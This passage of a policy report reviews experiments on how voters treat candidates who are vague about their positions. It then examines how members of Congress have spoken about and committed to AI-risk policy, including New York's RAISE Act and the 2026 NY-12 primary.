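The models make different predictions about how voters treat a vague candidate, and election results cannot easily show which is right. Tomz and Van Houweling point out that evidence from real campaigns is biased in both directions. Candidates tend to be vague in front of audiences that will tolerate it, which makes vagueness look less harmful to them than it is. Voters also follow candidates they already like more closely and so know more about where those candidates stand, which makes vagueness look more harmful than it is. An experimenter can avoid both problems by writing the candidates' statements and assigning them to voters at random.

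### A single position against a range

In August 2007 the two political scientists ran such an experiment in a nationally representative internet survey of 1,001 American adults. Respondents first chose among seven options for government services such as health and education, from a large increase to a large decrease. They then chose between two candidates. One took a single position, such as a medium increase. The other wanted to increase services, or to decrease them, "but did not say how much", which left three of the seven options open. In another pair, the vague candidate's range was nearer the middle of the scale. Half the respondents saw candidates with letters for names, and the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

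The distance between voters' positions and the candidates' mattered most. Without party labels, 4 percent of voters chose the vague candidate when the middle of her range was at least four points farther from them than her rival's position, and 94 percent chose her when it was at least four points closer. Vagueness mattered much less, as results from the closer contests show.

| Where the candidates stood | Chose the vague candidate, no party labels | Chose the vague candidate, party labels |
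|---|---|---|
| Precise candidate one point closer | 22% | 24% |
| Equally close, precise candidate in the middle of the vague one's range | 32% | 50% |
| Equally close, on opposite sides of the voter | 64% | 62% |
| Vague candidate one point closer | 79% | 72% |

About two thirds of respondents preferred the clear candidate when two unlabeled candidates differed only in clarity, but almost two thirds preferred the vague one when the candidates stood on opposite sides of the voter. Swing voters usually face the second kind of choice, because the parties tend to stand on either side of them. Tomz and Van Houweling don't know why the results differ, but they suspect that when nothing else separates two candidates, respondents take it as a criticism if one is described as vague.

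Some choices fit none of the lottery models. When the precise candidate held exactly the respondent's position, the vague candidate could be no closer to it, yet 25 percent of respondents chose the vague candidate when they saw no party labels, and 40 percent did when they saw them. Mistakes probably explain part of this, since earlier research by the same two scholars found an error rate of about 15 percent. The two suggest that some voters also like candidates who seem flexible.

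To isolate the effect of vagueness, the researchers showed respondents the same contests again but replaced the vague candidate with a precise one at the middle of the range. Without labels, being vague gained a candidate 0.8 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. With labels, it gained 2.1 points, and 3.6 points when the two candidates were about equally close to the voter. So vagueness did not hurt candidates on average, and its benefit would matter only in a close race.

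Attitudes to risk had a larger effect. Respondents who said they preferred to avoid risks were 9 points less likely to choose the vague candidate when there were no labels. But most respondents said they did not mind risks or even enjoyed them. The question was about risk in general, so it does not show how they would feel about a gamble on policy. People who were extremely sure of their own view on services were also about 9 points less likely to choose the vague candidate, though the margin of error just includes zero. If the pattern holds, it should help vague candidates on AI licensing, where few voters have a firm opinion.

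### Why party labels change the result

When candidates had party labels, the effects of risk aversion and certainty shrank to about 5 points each and were no longer distinguishable from zero. Party loyalty had a larger effect. Compared with an independent, a respondent from the vague candidate's party was 34 points more likely to choose that candidate, and a respondent from the opposing party was 32 points less likely.

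Loyalty should help a precise candidate as much as a vague one, so it cannot explain why vagueness helps more when candidates have party labels. The explanation lies in how voters guess a vague candidate's real position. When asked which of the three possible positions a vague candidate would really take, respondents on average placed a candidate of their own party 0.32 points closer to themselves than the middle of the candidate's range. They placed a candidate of the other party only 0.11 points farther away, a difference that cannot be distinguished from zero. Independents showed no clear bias.

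A vague Democrat can look better to Democrats without looking worse to Republicans. When the candidate from respondents' own party switched from precise to vague, 7 of the 14 people who had preferred her opponent switched to her and only 1 of the other 100 switched away, a net gain of 5.3 points. When the opposing party's candidate became vague, she gained four people and lost four. These groups are very small, and the true gain among voters in her own party could plausibly be from 2 to 9 points.

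The bias shifted candidates' perceived positions by only a third of a point on a seven-point scale. That could win back a Democrat who is torn between the candidates, but not one who strongly disagrees with her party's nominee. The experiment did not include a primary, where all candidates have the same party label, but Tomz and Van Houweling expected vagueness to help there, or at least to do no harm.

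Their vague candidate was also fairly informative, since she ruled out four of the seven options and voters knew which direction she favored. She resembles a politician at level 2 on the commitment scale. Tomz and Van Houweling warned that voters might accept a moderate range but shun a totally vague candidate, and a level 1 candidate is nearly that vague.

### When voters cannot tell what the range is

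A German experiment came closer to testing total vagueness. Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, distinguishes risk, where voters know which positions a party might take and how likely each one is, from uncertainty, where they don't. Political scientists often treat the two as the same. Shepsle's lottery is a case of risk, and so is a candidate whose range of positions appears as a bracket on a scale.

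In February 2021, 1,593 German voters chose between two parties, A and B, placed on an eleven-point scale from left to right. When one party had a single position and the other a range of three points, 50.5 percent chose the precise party and 49.5 percent the unclear one. The split was also nearly even in the two kinds of tie that had produced lopsided results in the United States. So the American finding that voters are on average indifferent to a known range held in Germany, on a different scale.

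Tiemann then replaced the diagrams with short descriptions. One party always had a precise position, four on the scale if it was left-liberal and eight if it was center-right. The description of its rival on the other side varied between groups of about 400 people.

- When the rival's policies lay "somewhere at 3, 4, or 5" (or the matching range on the right), 59.8 percent chose the precise party.
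- When the rival's leaders had avoided taking positions on the main issues and would not say what they planned to do in office, 74.9 percent chose the precise party.
- When the rival had just patched up a fight between two internal camps, and nobody knew which would prevail, 70.8 percent chose the precise party.

Tiemann concludes that voters tolerate risk but dislike uncertainty, but the first figure is hard to interpret. Tiemann sees no difference between it and the result in a group that saw two precise parties, where 60.5 percent chose the left-liberal one. But Tiemann also reports assigning the precise party to the left or the right at random. In that case the fair benchmark is 50 percent, and the unclear party already lost about ten points by stating a range when people read about it in words. It still lost a further 15 points when it evaded the questions.

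Tiemann estimates that, when both parties were equally close to a voter, a party in the two uncertain conditions would get less than a quarter of the vote. To tie, it had to be about two points closer to the voter on the eleven-point scale. Respondents still gave distance the same weight as before, which suggests that they thought less of the party itself, perhaps judging it unprincipled or incompetent. Tiemann acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate that judgment from worry about policy.

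A candidate who says only that AI must be safe looks more like the evasive party than like the candidate with a range of three points. But Tiemann told respondents that the leaders were dodging, and real voters may never notice unless someone points it out. Tomz and Van Houweling recall that Gary Hart benefited from being vague in the 1984 Democratic primary until Walter Mondale asked him in a televised debate, "Where's the beef?" A candidate can also defend her vagueness. Hillary Clinton declined to say whether she would raise the cap on payroll taxes, explaining that she did not want to start negotiating before there was a bipartisan process. Neither experiment tested such attacks and defenses against each other.

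Tiemann describes a 2023 study in which Nasr showed about 22,000 people in fourteen European countries party statements on European integration. Nasr compared vague statements with ambivalent ones, reversals and purely negative messages. The effect on votes depended on the type of statement and on the contest, and unclear statements were a winning strategy in many settings.

### Two extremes against a known centrist

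In Tolvanen's theory, voters at opposite extremes can each have good reason to think that a vague candidate agrees with them. To test this, Tolvanen, Tremewan and Wagner (2021), in *Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences*, held elections with 400 paid participants in a laboratory at the University of Vienna. Each election had 15 voters and two candidates, and everyone received a colored ball. White and black stood for the two extremes and gray for the center, though the instructions did not mention politics. The balls came from one of two urns. One held seven white balls, two black and six gray, and the other had the numbers of white and black reversed. Participants did not know which urn was in use, so a voter with a white ball had reason to believe that white was the more common extreme and that any candidate who was not gray was probably white too.

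Candidates could promise white, gray or black, or they could promise "white or black" and choose after winning. A voter earned 15 points if her own color won. White and black voters each earned 8 points if gray won and 5 if the opposite extreme won.

White and black voters choosing between the vague candidate and a gray one picked the vague candidate 54 percent of the time when they knew neither candidate's color in advance. When they knew that the rival was a centrist, the figure rose to 63 percent, as the theory predicts. Nearly all of the increase came from participants who had done well in a separate game of guessing what others would guess. Their support rose from 51 to 73 percent, while everyone else's stayed at about 56 percent.

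Candidates used the strategy less than the theory suggests. Extreme candidates made the vague promise in just under 30 percent of elections, whether or not the rival was a known centrist. Against a known centrist, extreme candidates who had shown in another test that they understood correlation made the promise 46 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the rest.

The payoffs may explain much of the voters' enthusiasm. Even a voter who ignored the urns and treated the vague promise as a coin toss would expect 10 points from it, compared with 8 from gray. Aragonès and Postlewaite would call these preferences intense, because the second choice was worth much less than the first. Vague candidates were still unlikely to win. An election had nine white and black voters, and 63 percent of nine is fewer than six votes, when a candidate needed eight. But extreme candidates had no better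 option. One who openly promised her own color should have lost to a centrist every time, since gray voters and the opposite extreme formed a majority.

### A vague candidate between two clear ones

In a June 2019 debate in the Democratic presidential primary, Kamala Harris indicated that she would abolish private health insurance, and the next day she said she had misunderstood the question. *How ambiguity on healthcare may have cost Kamala Harris* (Simas, 2021) describes an experiment that September with 970 Democrats. All of them read real statements in which Joe Biden opposed Medicare for All, a government insurance plan for everyone, and Elizabeth Warren supported it. Half saw Harris clearly supporting the plan, and half saw an ambiguous statement from her.

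When Harris was vaguer, the predicted chance of choosing her rose from 11 to 43 percent among Democrats who disliked risk and preferred private insurance, because her statement left open the possibility that they could keep their plans. Vagueness hurt her among Democrats who accepted risk and wanted the government plan. Their chance of choosing Warren rose from 48 to 61 percent, because Warren clearly supported that plan and Harris might not.

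Simas thinks the losses outweighed the gains, since more than 80 percent of Democrats believed the government was responsible for making sure Americans had health coverage. That poll is weak evidence of the size of the two groups, because someone can hold that view and still want to keep private insurance. It is clearer that ambiguity lost Harris some supporters and won her others. It also narrowed her lead over Donald Trump in favorability ratings by more than 10 points, although it did not lead Democrats to vote for him.

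Simas stresses that Harris had a clear rival on either side, the kind of crowded field where Aragonès and Postlewaite expect vagueness to fail. A Democrat who avoided the question of an AI pause would be in a similar position if one opponent backed a pause and another rejected it. The part about risk is harder to apply to AI. Abolishing private insurance was plainly the riskier option, so cautious voters preferred the candidate who might not do it. But a cautious voter might fear that strict AI rules would hold back the economy, or might fear a future without them.

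### Choosing a candidate and turning out for her

Participants in the American, German and Harris experiments could state their preferred candidate with one click, but voting takes time and effort. In *Choice vs. Action*, Krupnikov and Ryan (2017) ran three experiments in which participants had to bear a cost to vote, and they argue that many people who pick the ambiguous candidate never go on to vote for that candidate.

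A small difference in turnout would cancel the gains in the other experiments. Suppose 52 of 100 people prefer a vague candidate and 48 prefer a clear one. If 50 percent of the vague candidate's supporters vote and 60 percent of the clear candidate's do, the clear candidate wins by about 29 votes to 26. Simas's favorability result raises the same concern, since people are less likely to vote when they see less difference between the candidates.

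Evidence from actual House races also suggests that ambiguity hurts candidates. Cahill and Stone (2018) used survey data from the 2010 congressional elections and measured a candidate's ambiguity by how much political experts disagreed about how liberal or conservative she was. Voters were less likely to choose a candidate who was vaguer than her opponent, and they rated her lower on honesty and integrity. The predicted loss was about four percentage points across the whole range of the data, from races where the Democrat was much vaguer to races where the Republican was much vaguer, so the loss in a typical race would be smaller.

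The method has weaknesses that an experiment would avoid. Experts may disagree about a candidate because she is little known or holds an unusual mix of views, rather than because she is evasive. She may also be vague because her campaign is already in trouble. Other studies of real elections have had conflicting results. Tolvanen and colleagues cite one that found more support for parties that made broad appeals and another that found less support for candidates who did. Cahill and Stone themselves mention Conor Lamb, a Democrat who narrowly won a Republican district in Pennsylvania in 2018 while the press criticized him for avoiding clear positions.

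### Broken promises and the price of a pledge

A candidate who is vague to win an election may also benefit later, when she has to vote on a bill. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Thomson and Schneider 2026) describes a British prime minister who promised to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands" and could not. If he had promised only to control migration, voters would have found it harder to say that he had failed.

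Schneider and Thomson tested this idea in a preregistered experiment for their book on globalization and democracy, fixing their hypotheses and analysis in advance. In the summer of 2024, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 4,277 American adults, who read about a fictional state legislature candidate from the party they preferred. One group read a clear promise that matched their own view, either to end tax breaks for large companies or to expand them. A second group read a vague statement in favor of tax policies that help the economy grow, and a third read an ambivalent statement that took both sides.

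Clark won, and the legislature voted on new tax breaks. The researchers randomly varied whether he voted as the respondent wanted. They also told some respondents that economic conditions had changed since the campaign. Opponents of tax breaks, for example, read that large companies had begun moving abroad. Respondents then rated how much they liked Clark, from 0 to 10.

| How Clark voted | Rating after a clear promise | Rating after a vague statement |
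|---|---|---|
| As the respondent wanted | 6.75 | 6.74 |
| Against the respondent's wishes | 4.36 | 4.89 |
| Against the respondent's wishes, after an economic shock | 4.81 | 5.31 |

Breaking a clear promise lowered Clark's rating by 2.39 points. Making a vague statement instead reduced that loss by about half a point, or a little over a fifth, but respondents still disliked him for the vote itself. The excuse of an economic shock helped nearly as much, raising his rating by 0.45 points when he had broken a clear promise. The ambivalent statement protected him about as well as the vague one when he went against the respondent's wishes, but it lowered his rating from 6.74 to 6.33 when he did what the respondent wanted.

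Every respondent judged a politician of their own party. Partisans tend to read their own side's vague statements generously, so vagueness may protect a politician less among independents and opponents. The survey also measured how much people liked Clark, and an officeholder's rating can fall by half a point without any loss of votes.

The experiment is also relevant to pledges, the opposite of strategic ambiguity. A pledge is a signed public promise to support or oppose a defined policy, which makes later retreat visible. Clark's clear promise was less formal, but it defined his position well enough for voters to see when he had abandoned it. Voters rated him no higher for keeping it than after a vague statement. A candidate who makes a clear promise must therefore hope to gain from it before the election, for instance by attracting people who want certainty, such as the Democrats who favored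 Medicare for All.

A clear promise changes a politician's incentives after the election. Clark gained 2.39 points by voting as respondents wanted if he had promised to, and 1.85 if he had been vague, so the promise raised the reward for following through by almost 30 percent. Breaking it did most harm to his reputation for keeping campaign promises, which fell to 3.98 out of 10, compared with 5.03 when he cast the same vote after being vague. This implies that voters would punish a legislator more for voting against compulsory AI testing if the legislator had promised it than if the legislator had promised only safety. The difference may not outweigh pressure from donors or party leaders. A signed pledge might well increase the punishment, because opponents could show voters the signature.

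### What an experiment on AI would need

None of the experiments above concerned AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one that did, but it varied policies rather than candidates. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, about four times the effect of either other feature. Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences, but people who thought AI riskier leaned more strongly toward safety.

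The result suggests that an American candidate can say that safety should come before innovation without losing many votes. It does not show what happens when she names a specific policy, because the proposals stated only that goal and did not mention testing, licensing or a pause. It also cannot show whether voters would punish a candidate for stopping at the goal.

A direct test could borrow from the earlier studies. Researchers would first ask respondents which of the six options in the opening example they prefer, from no new rules to a pause. They would also ask how sure respondents are and how much AI matters to their vote. Respondents would then choose between two candidates with positions on several issues, so that AI was no more prominent than in a campaign. The researchers would randomly vary one candidate's statement on AI.

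- At level 1 she would say that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
- At level 2 she would say that government must require more of developers, without saying what.
- At level 3 she would name compulsory testing, licensing or a pause, with a third of this group reading each. If she named only one of them, the researchers could not tell a dislike of clarity from a dislike of that policy. Simas's experiment has this problem, since the clear Harris always supported Medicare for All.

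The opponent would back a particular rule in some versions and be vague in others, since Simas's results suggest that it matters whether the opponent is clear. Some respondents would see a Democrat against a Republican, some a primary within their own party, and some no party labels. To test Tiemann's explanation, the researchers would tell some respondents that the candidate had refused to name a policy when a reporter asked. Some of these respondents would also read her defense that the technology is changing too fast to settle the details now.

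Respondents would also guess which policy the vague candidate favors, which would show whether they assume she wants what they want. They would have to give up part of their payment to vote, as in Krupnikov and Ryan's study. Finally, they would learn how the winner had voted on a testing bill and rate her again, as in the experiment with Gary Clark.

Such an experiment would need a large sample because the effect may be small. Vagueness moved votes by two to four points in the American experiment. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups in a close race, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group. Detecting a ten-point effect, like those in Tiemann's study, would take only about 400 in each. Comparing the three levels of commitment in one kind of contest could therefore take more than 13,000 respondents, nearly as many as Lundgren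 and Tallberg surveyed in all seven countries.

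## What members of Congress have said about AI risk, and what they have committed to

In the experiments, researchers wrote the candidates' statements, so they knew exactly how vague each one was. But to tell whether a member of Congress is being vague about AI risk, someone has to collect what she has said, judge how many policies it leaves open, and consider whether she could have said more. Several people attempted parts of this in 2026, and their results differ, largely because they measured different things.

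In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) announced a public record that gives members letter grades for their statements on existential risk, the danger that AI could end humanity. An A or a B means the member has made statements that take catastrophic risk seriously. In the next Congress, 42 senators and 120 representatives (28 percent of the House) have one of those grades.

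### How reliable the grades are

Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did the research and assigned the first grades using Amram's rubric. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade and changed a few. The House grades got a less thorough check, so the figure of 120 is less certain than the figure of 42.

Mistakes tend to inflate a count like this one, because most representatives are not in the group Amram is counting. Suppose Claude misgrades 5 percent of members in each direction. If 109 representatives really take the risk seriously, Claude would miss about 5 of them and wrongly add about 16 of the other 326, for a total of 120. Nobody has published the error rate. To estimate it, a second person could grade a sample of representatives without seeing Claude's grades. Amram's review of the senators is a weaker test, because a reviewer who starts from an existing grade may be inclined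 to accept it.

Another project, DConAI, tracks members' views on a broader range of AI topics, and Amram has proposed merging the two. Comparing them first would be useful because it would show how often graders disagree about the same members.

The count also depends on everything members have said, however long ago, so it can easily rise but will rarely fall. A representative who gave one alarmed speech and then dropped the subject may keep her grade. The count is therefore better evidence that members have voiced concern than that they are still concerned.

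### Many worried senators, two signatures

A member can get a high grade from Amram without committing to a policy. Amram gives a strong A to Chris Van Hollen, the Maryland Democrat who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate, and a B to Schumer. Amram quotes Van Hollen's statement that "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today," which, taken alone, is level 1 on the commitment scale.

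Amram tracks members' positions on four safety-related policies separately from the grades, which makes it possible to distinguish concern from support for a particular measure. Putting their name on a bill is a stricter test of members' support. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would require the Energy Department to set up a program for evaluating advanced AI. Late that year, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) tracking page of the same title listed one Democratic cosponsor and no Republican cosponsors. Only two senators had signed the bill, compared with the 42 whom Amram later graded A or B.

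The comparison exaggerates the gap. The two counts are about a year apart, and more members voiced concern in the meantime. Some of the 42 may prefer another bill, and senators often vote for bills that they never cosponsor. But even if ten times as many senators would have voted for the act as had signed on to it, they would be fewer than half of the 42. Amram finds the Senate count encouraging and thinks Congress could act in 2027. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so even 42 senators who agreed on a text would need more support.

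Members' public remarks often stop well short of proposing legislative text. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports a hearing at which Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members. Neither remark asked for a law, so both are level 1. After Anthropic insiders warned in September 2026 that AI could end humanity, one House Democrat said that Congress should "act with urgency", which is level 2 (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

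Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, is harder to place. *What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, 2026) quotes him on a bill he was preparing, which would require artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to be "aligned with human values". He named a law and a duty, which suggests level 3. But hardly anyone disagrees with that goal, and his statement includes no way for a regulator to test for it, so level 2 might fit better. Sponsoring the finished bill would put him at level 4.

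Quotations can also make a politician who has taken a specific position look vague. Roe quotes Blumenthal as saying that "The urgency here demands action", and Hawley as saying that Americanism cannot coexist with "the transhumanist revolution". From these remarks alone, a grader would put Blumenthal at level 2 and Hawley at level 1 at most. But both had reached level 4 by introducing their bill. A fair coding gives each member the highest level they have reached on a particular question, and finding that level requires searching bills and votes as well as speeches.

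Members may be more willing to commit when they face a specific proposal. In November 2025 the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) surveyed its members about using the annual defense bill to override state AI laws, and a supermajority voted to oppose doing so. The survey was about who should regulate AI, so it shows little about which duties those members would place on developers.

### The change since January

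In January 2026 Roe had an earlier Claude model search for every member's public statements on AI, and it found no substantial quotes from 151 members. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. Roughly 20 took AGI seriously, or were what Roe called "AGI-pilled".

Roe names 21 people who took AGI seriously in January. They are not directly comparable to Amram's 162 members, because taking AGI seriously is different from fearing it. Roe describes seven of the 21, six of whom were Republicans, as mainly or only concerned about losing a race with China. The other 14, five senators and nine representatives, had at least some concern for safety, though Roe qualifies a few of these with "somewhat" or "maybe".

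| | Members Roe described as at least possibly concerned about safety, January 2026 | Members Amram graded A or B, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | 5 | 42 |
| House | 9 | 120 |

Concern almost certainly grew, but the table cannot show by how much. Roe's 14 members had to take AGI seriously before their concern about safety counted, while Amram's only had to take catastrophic risk seriously. A senator who feared AI-designed viruses but had never mentioned AGI could be missing from the first column but appear in the second. Amram's count also covers a Congress with different members. Roe checked the published quotes and found the scores reasonable but noisy. Regrading the January statements with Amram's rubric would separate a change in Congress from a change in method.

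The warnings of September 2026 probably explain some of the rise, and other events that year also gave members reasons to speak. Members found it easier to express concern than to agree on a remedy, as the models of vagueness would suggest. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in September, in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, that lawmakers remained divided.

### What a middle score means

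In September 2026 Newsweek published a scorecard that rates members from 1, an AI skeptic, to 5, an AI booster. It covers 537 members and draws on votes, bills and public statements, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Its five categories are safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centers. Many lawmakers scored between the extremes.

A score in the middle could describe very different politicians. The four in this table are invented.

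| Lawmaker's record | Score from 1 to 5 | Commitment level |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors a bill requiring safety reports and nothing more | 3 | 4 |
| Votes for strict testing (scored 1) and for overriding state AI laws (scored 5) | 3 | 5 |
| Says that AI brings both promise and danger | 3 | 1 |
| Has no record, so the scorer enters the midpoint | 3 | 0 |

The first lawmaker is a moderate, and a voter knows what she wants. The second has taken clear stands in opposite directions, which an average would hide. The third is vague, and the fourth may have no view at all. If a lawmaker's position is the set of policies a voter thinks the lawmaker might support, the first lawmaker's set contains one policy and the fourth's contains all of them, but both sets have the same midpoint.

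Scorers can avoid this by publishing the range of a member's positions and the amount of evidence behind the score, and by leaving the score blank when there is no evidence. Newsweek rated every sitting member, but *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, from the Washington news site NOTUS, found enough public material to classify only 256. Newsweek could also use votes, which nearly every member casts, but a vote on a large package may reveal little about a member's view of AI, so some of Newsweek's scores probably rest on thin evidence.

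Thin evidence could also make the parties look more alike than they are. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes the parties' averages as close in every category except data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. On national security, according to Newsroom America, Democrats averaged 3.9 and Republicans 4.4. For example, if Democrats with a record on safety averaged 2 and Republicans with one averaged 4, giving a 3 to the half of each party with no record would move the averages to 2.5 and 3.5. The gap would halve even though no one's views had changed.

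Among the members NOTUS had enough material to classify, nearly 70 percent of Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60 percent of Democrats were generally critical. Roe had found no clear party split in how seriously members took AGI, although most of those most worried about existential risk were Democrats. These findings are compatible, since a Republican may want light regulation and still think that AGI is coming.

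None of these scales was designed to measure vagueness. The Center for AI Policy's *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024) came closer with a simpler scheme. In late August 2024, the advocacy group read the websites of the presidential tickets and selected Senate candidates. It gave a red light to sites that did not mention AI, yellow to those that mentioned it without a specific proposal, and green to those with at least one specific proposal. Red corresponds to level 0, yellow to level 1 or 2, and green to level 3 or above. The test is easy to repeat and does not depend on which view a candidate holds. However, a proposal about faked campaign videos earns the same green light as a proposal to license advanced AI. Scoring each question separately would fix that.

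### Silence, strategy and ignorance

After first classifying the members of Congress, NOTUS emailed each one to ask whether the label was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. Anxious staff for several Democrats labeled "critical" called and wrote to say that the word was too simple and that their bosses also cared about innovation. NOTUS ended up with a dozen fewer Democrats in that category. Without those changes, close to 70 percent of Democrats would have been labeled critical, about the same as the share of Republicans labeled positive.

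Dave Min, a California Democrat, had warned at a roundtable that without better planning for AI, "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". In reply to NOTUS, he called AI innovation exciting and said that its challenges required thoughtful and proactive attention, and NOTUS moved him to "mixed". He had gone from a warning to a statement with something for both sides, but his commitment level barely changed because neither statement named a policy. His office carries *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* on his website, so he was not hiding his interest in the subject.

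The complaints are some of the best evidence of deliberate positioning, because these offices acted on a view of how their bosses should appear. They may also have been correcting a crude label, though "positive" is just as crude and only one Democrat with that label objected. The only Republican office to request a change wanted its member moved from "mixed" to very positive. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the industry's election spending obviously affects members, which would give Democrats a reason to soften their criticism. Some Democrats also worry about China, so their mixed views may be sincere.

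Ignorance could explain much of Congress's silence on AI risk. In the 1990s, Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote technical reports for committees. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* argues that lobbyists, companies and outside groups now provide that expertise instead. Roe noticed that three of the members strongest on AI safety have technical training: Bill Foster is a physicist, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree and Don Beyer is studying machine learning. Their knowledge may have led them to speak up, though people already interested in AI are also more likely to study it.

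Lieu's record suggests how uncertainty can hold back a worried legislator. In *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 Politico report, he said that being scared of advanced models was not enough to legislate on and that he would need to know which harm a law was meant to stop. In 2026, after a concrete incident showed him a harm to legislate against, he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Moran. His 2024 explanation now looks fairly sincere, because someone who was only avoiding the question could have kept asking for more evidence.

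Several comparisons would help distinguish strategy from ignorance in other members.

- Researchers could ask members for their position in a confidential survey and again in public. Members who answer only in private have a view and are hiding it.
- They could brief a random half of willing offices on testing, licensing and a pause. If those offices then take more positions than the rest, ignorance was part of the problem.
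- They could compare what members say before and after announcing their retirement. A member who becomes specific once she no longer needs votes was probably being strategic, although she may also have had more time to learn.

A member may also fall between the two, as in Glazer's model, and understand the policies without knowing what her voters think of them. A confidential survey could identify such members by asking about both the policies and their voters' views.

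### What members risked by staying vague

Members of Congress had few chances to vote on AI rules. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported in mid-September that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing leaders for a vote on their bill, so no senator had yet reached level 5 on it. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and President Trump as opposed to regulation. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) found only one AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms, a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

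Members have voted on AI when they agreed on both the goal and the remedy. NOTUS cites the Take It Down Act, which bars the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. It passed 409 to 2 in one vote. A yes vote on that bill counts as level 5 on intimate images but does not show a member's position on catastrophic risk.

Members can also gain from being specific. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked on a bipartisan AI proposal that attracted some safety advocates and industry insiders. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* reported that this could give her credibility in a bid for a leadership post. Asked whether the work was good politics, Trahan said she didn't really think of it that way, then added, "But sure." Her rewards would come from colleagues and interest groups. A member without such ambitions could earn a place in Amram's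 count with level 1 concern, and no floor vote on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill had forced members to go further.

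## The 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, co-wrote a law on the companies that build the most advanced AI models. In October 2025 he entered the primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in the middle of Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. Investors in OpenAI paid for a campaign to stop him, and on June 23, 2026, he lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher. With 87 percent of the ballots counted, Lasher had 39.1 percent and Bores had 35 percent, according to Strauss (2026), in *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*.

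Lasher had co-sponsored the same law as Bores, and the AI industry did not single him out for it, so being specific may not be what hurt Bores.

### The RAISE Act and the governor's rewrite

Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in the Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the State Senate. Both houses passed it on June 12, 2025. The version they passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required a large developer to write and publish a safety protocol before releasing a frontier model (one trained with an enormous amount of computing). The developer would also have had to record its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Above all, it could not have released a model if the release would have created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths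 or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing crimes without meaningful human intervention.

In her approval message, Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She proposed replacing it with nearly the exact wording of SB 53, a weaker California law. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the sponsors won back a requirement that developers report serious incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days, and a new state office to oversee developers. They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models.

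Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Replacement signed in March 2026 |
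|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and implement a protocol | Write, publish and follow a framework |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments |
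| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

Cooley also lists an annual audit and whistleblower protections among the deletions, but the bill that passed in June contains neither.

Both versions are binding safety measures, because each imposes legal duties on developers, backed by penalties, but the duties differ. Under the replacement, the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company decides most of the commitments in it. The original would have let the attorney general argue in court that a model was too dangerous to release, even if the company's plan allowed the release.

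The rewrite made little difference to how supporters described the law. When the progressive group Our Revolution endorsed Bores, it said he had written the strongest AI safety law in the nation. Gounardes made a similar claim after the compromise, and it may well have been true, since the law's main competition was California's. But a voter who heard the claim would not have learned that the ban on releasing dangerous models had been removed.

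### Two supporters of the same law

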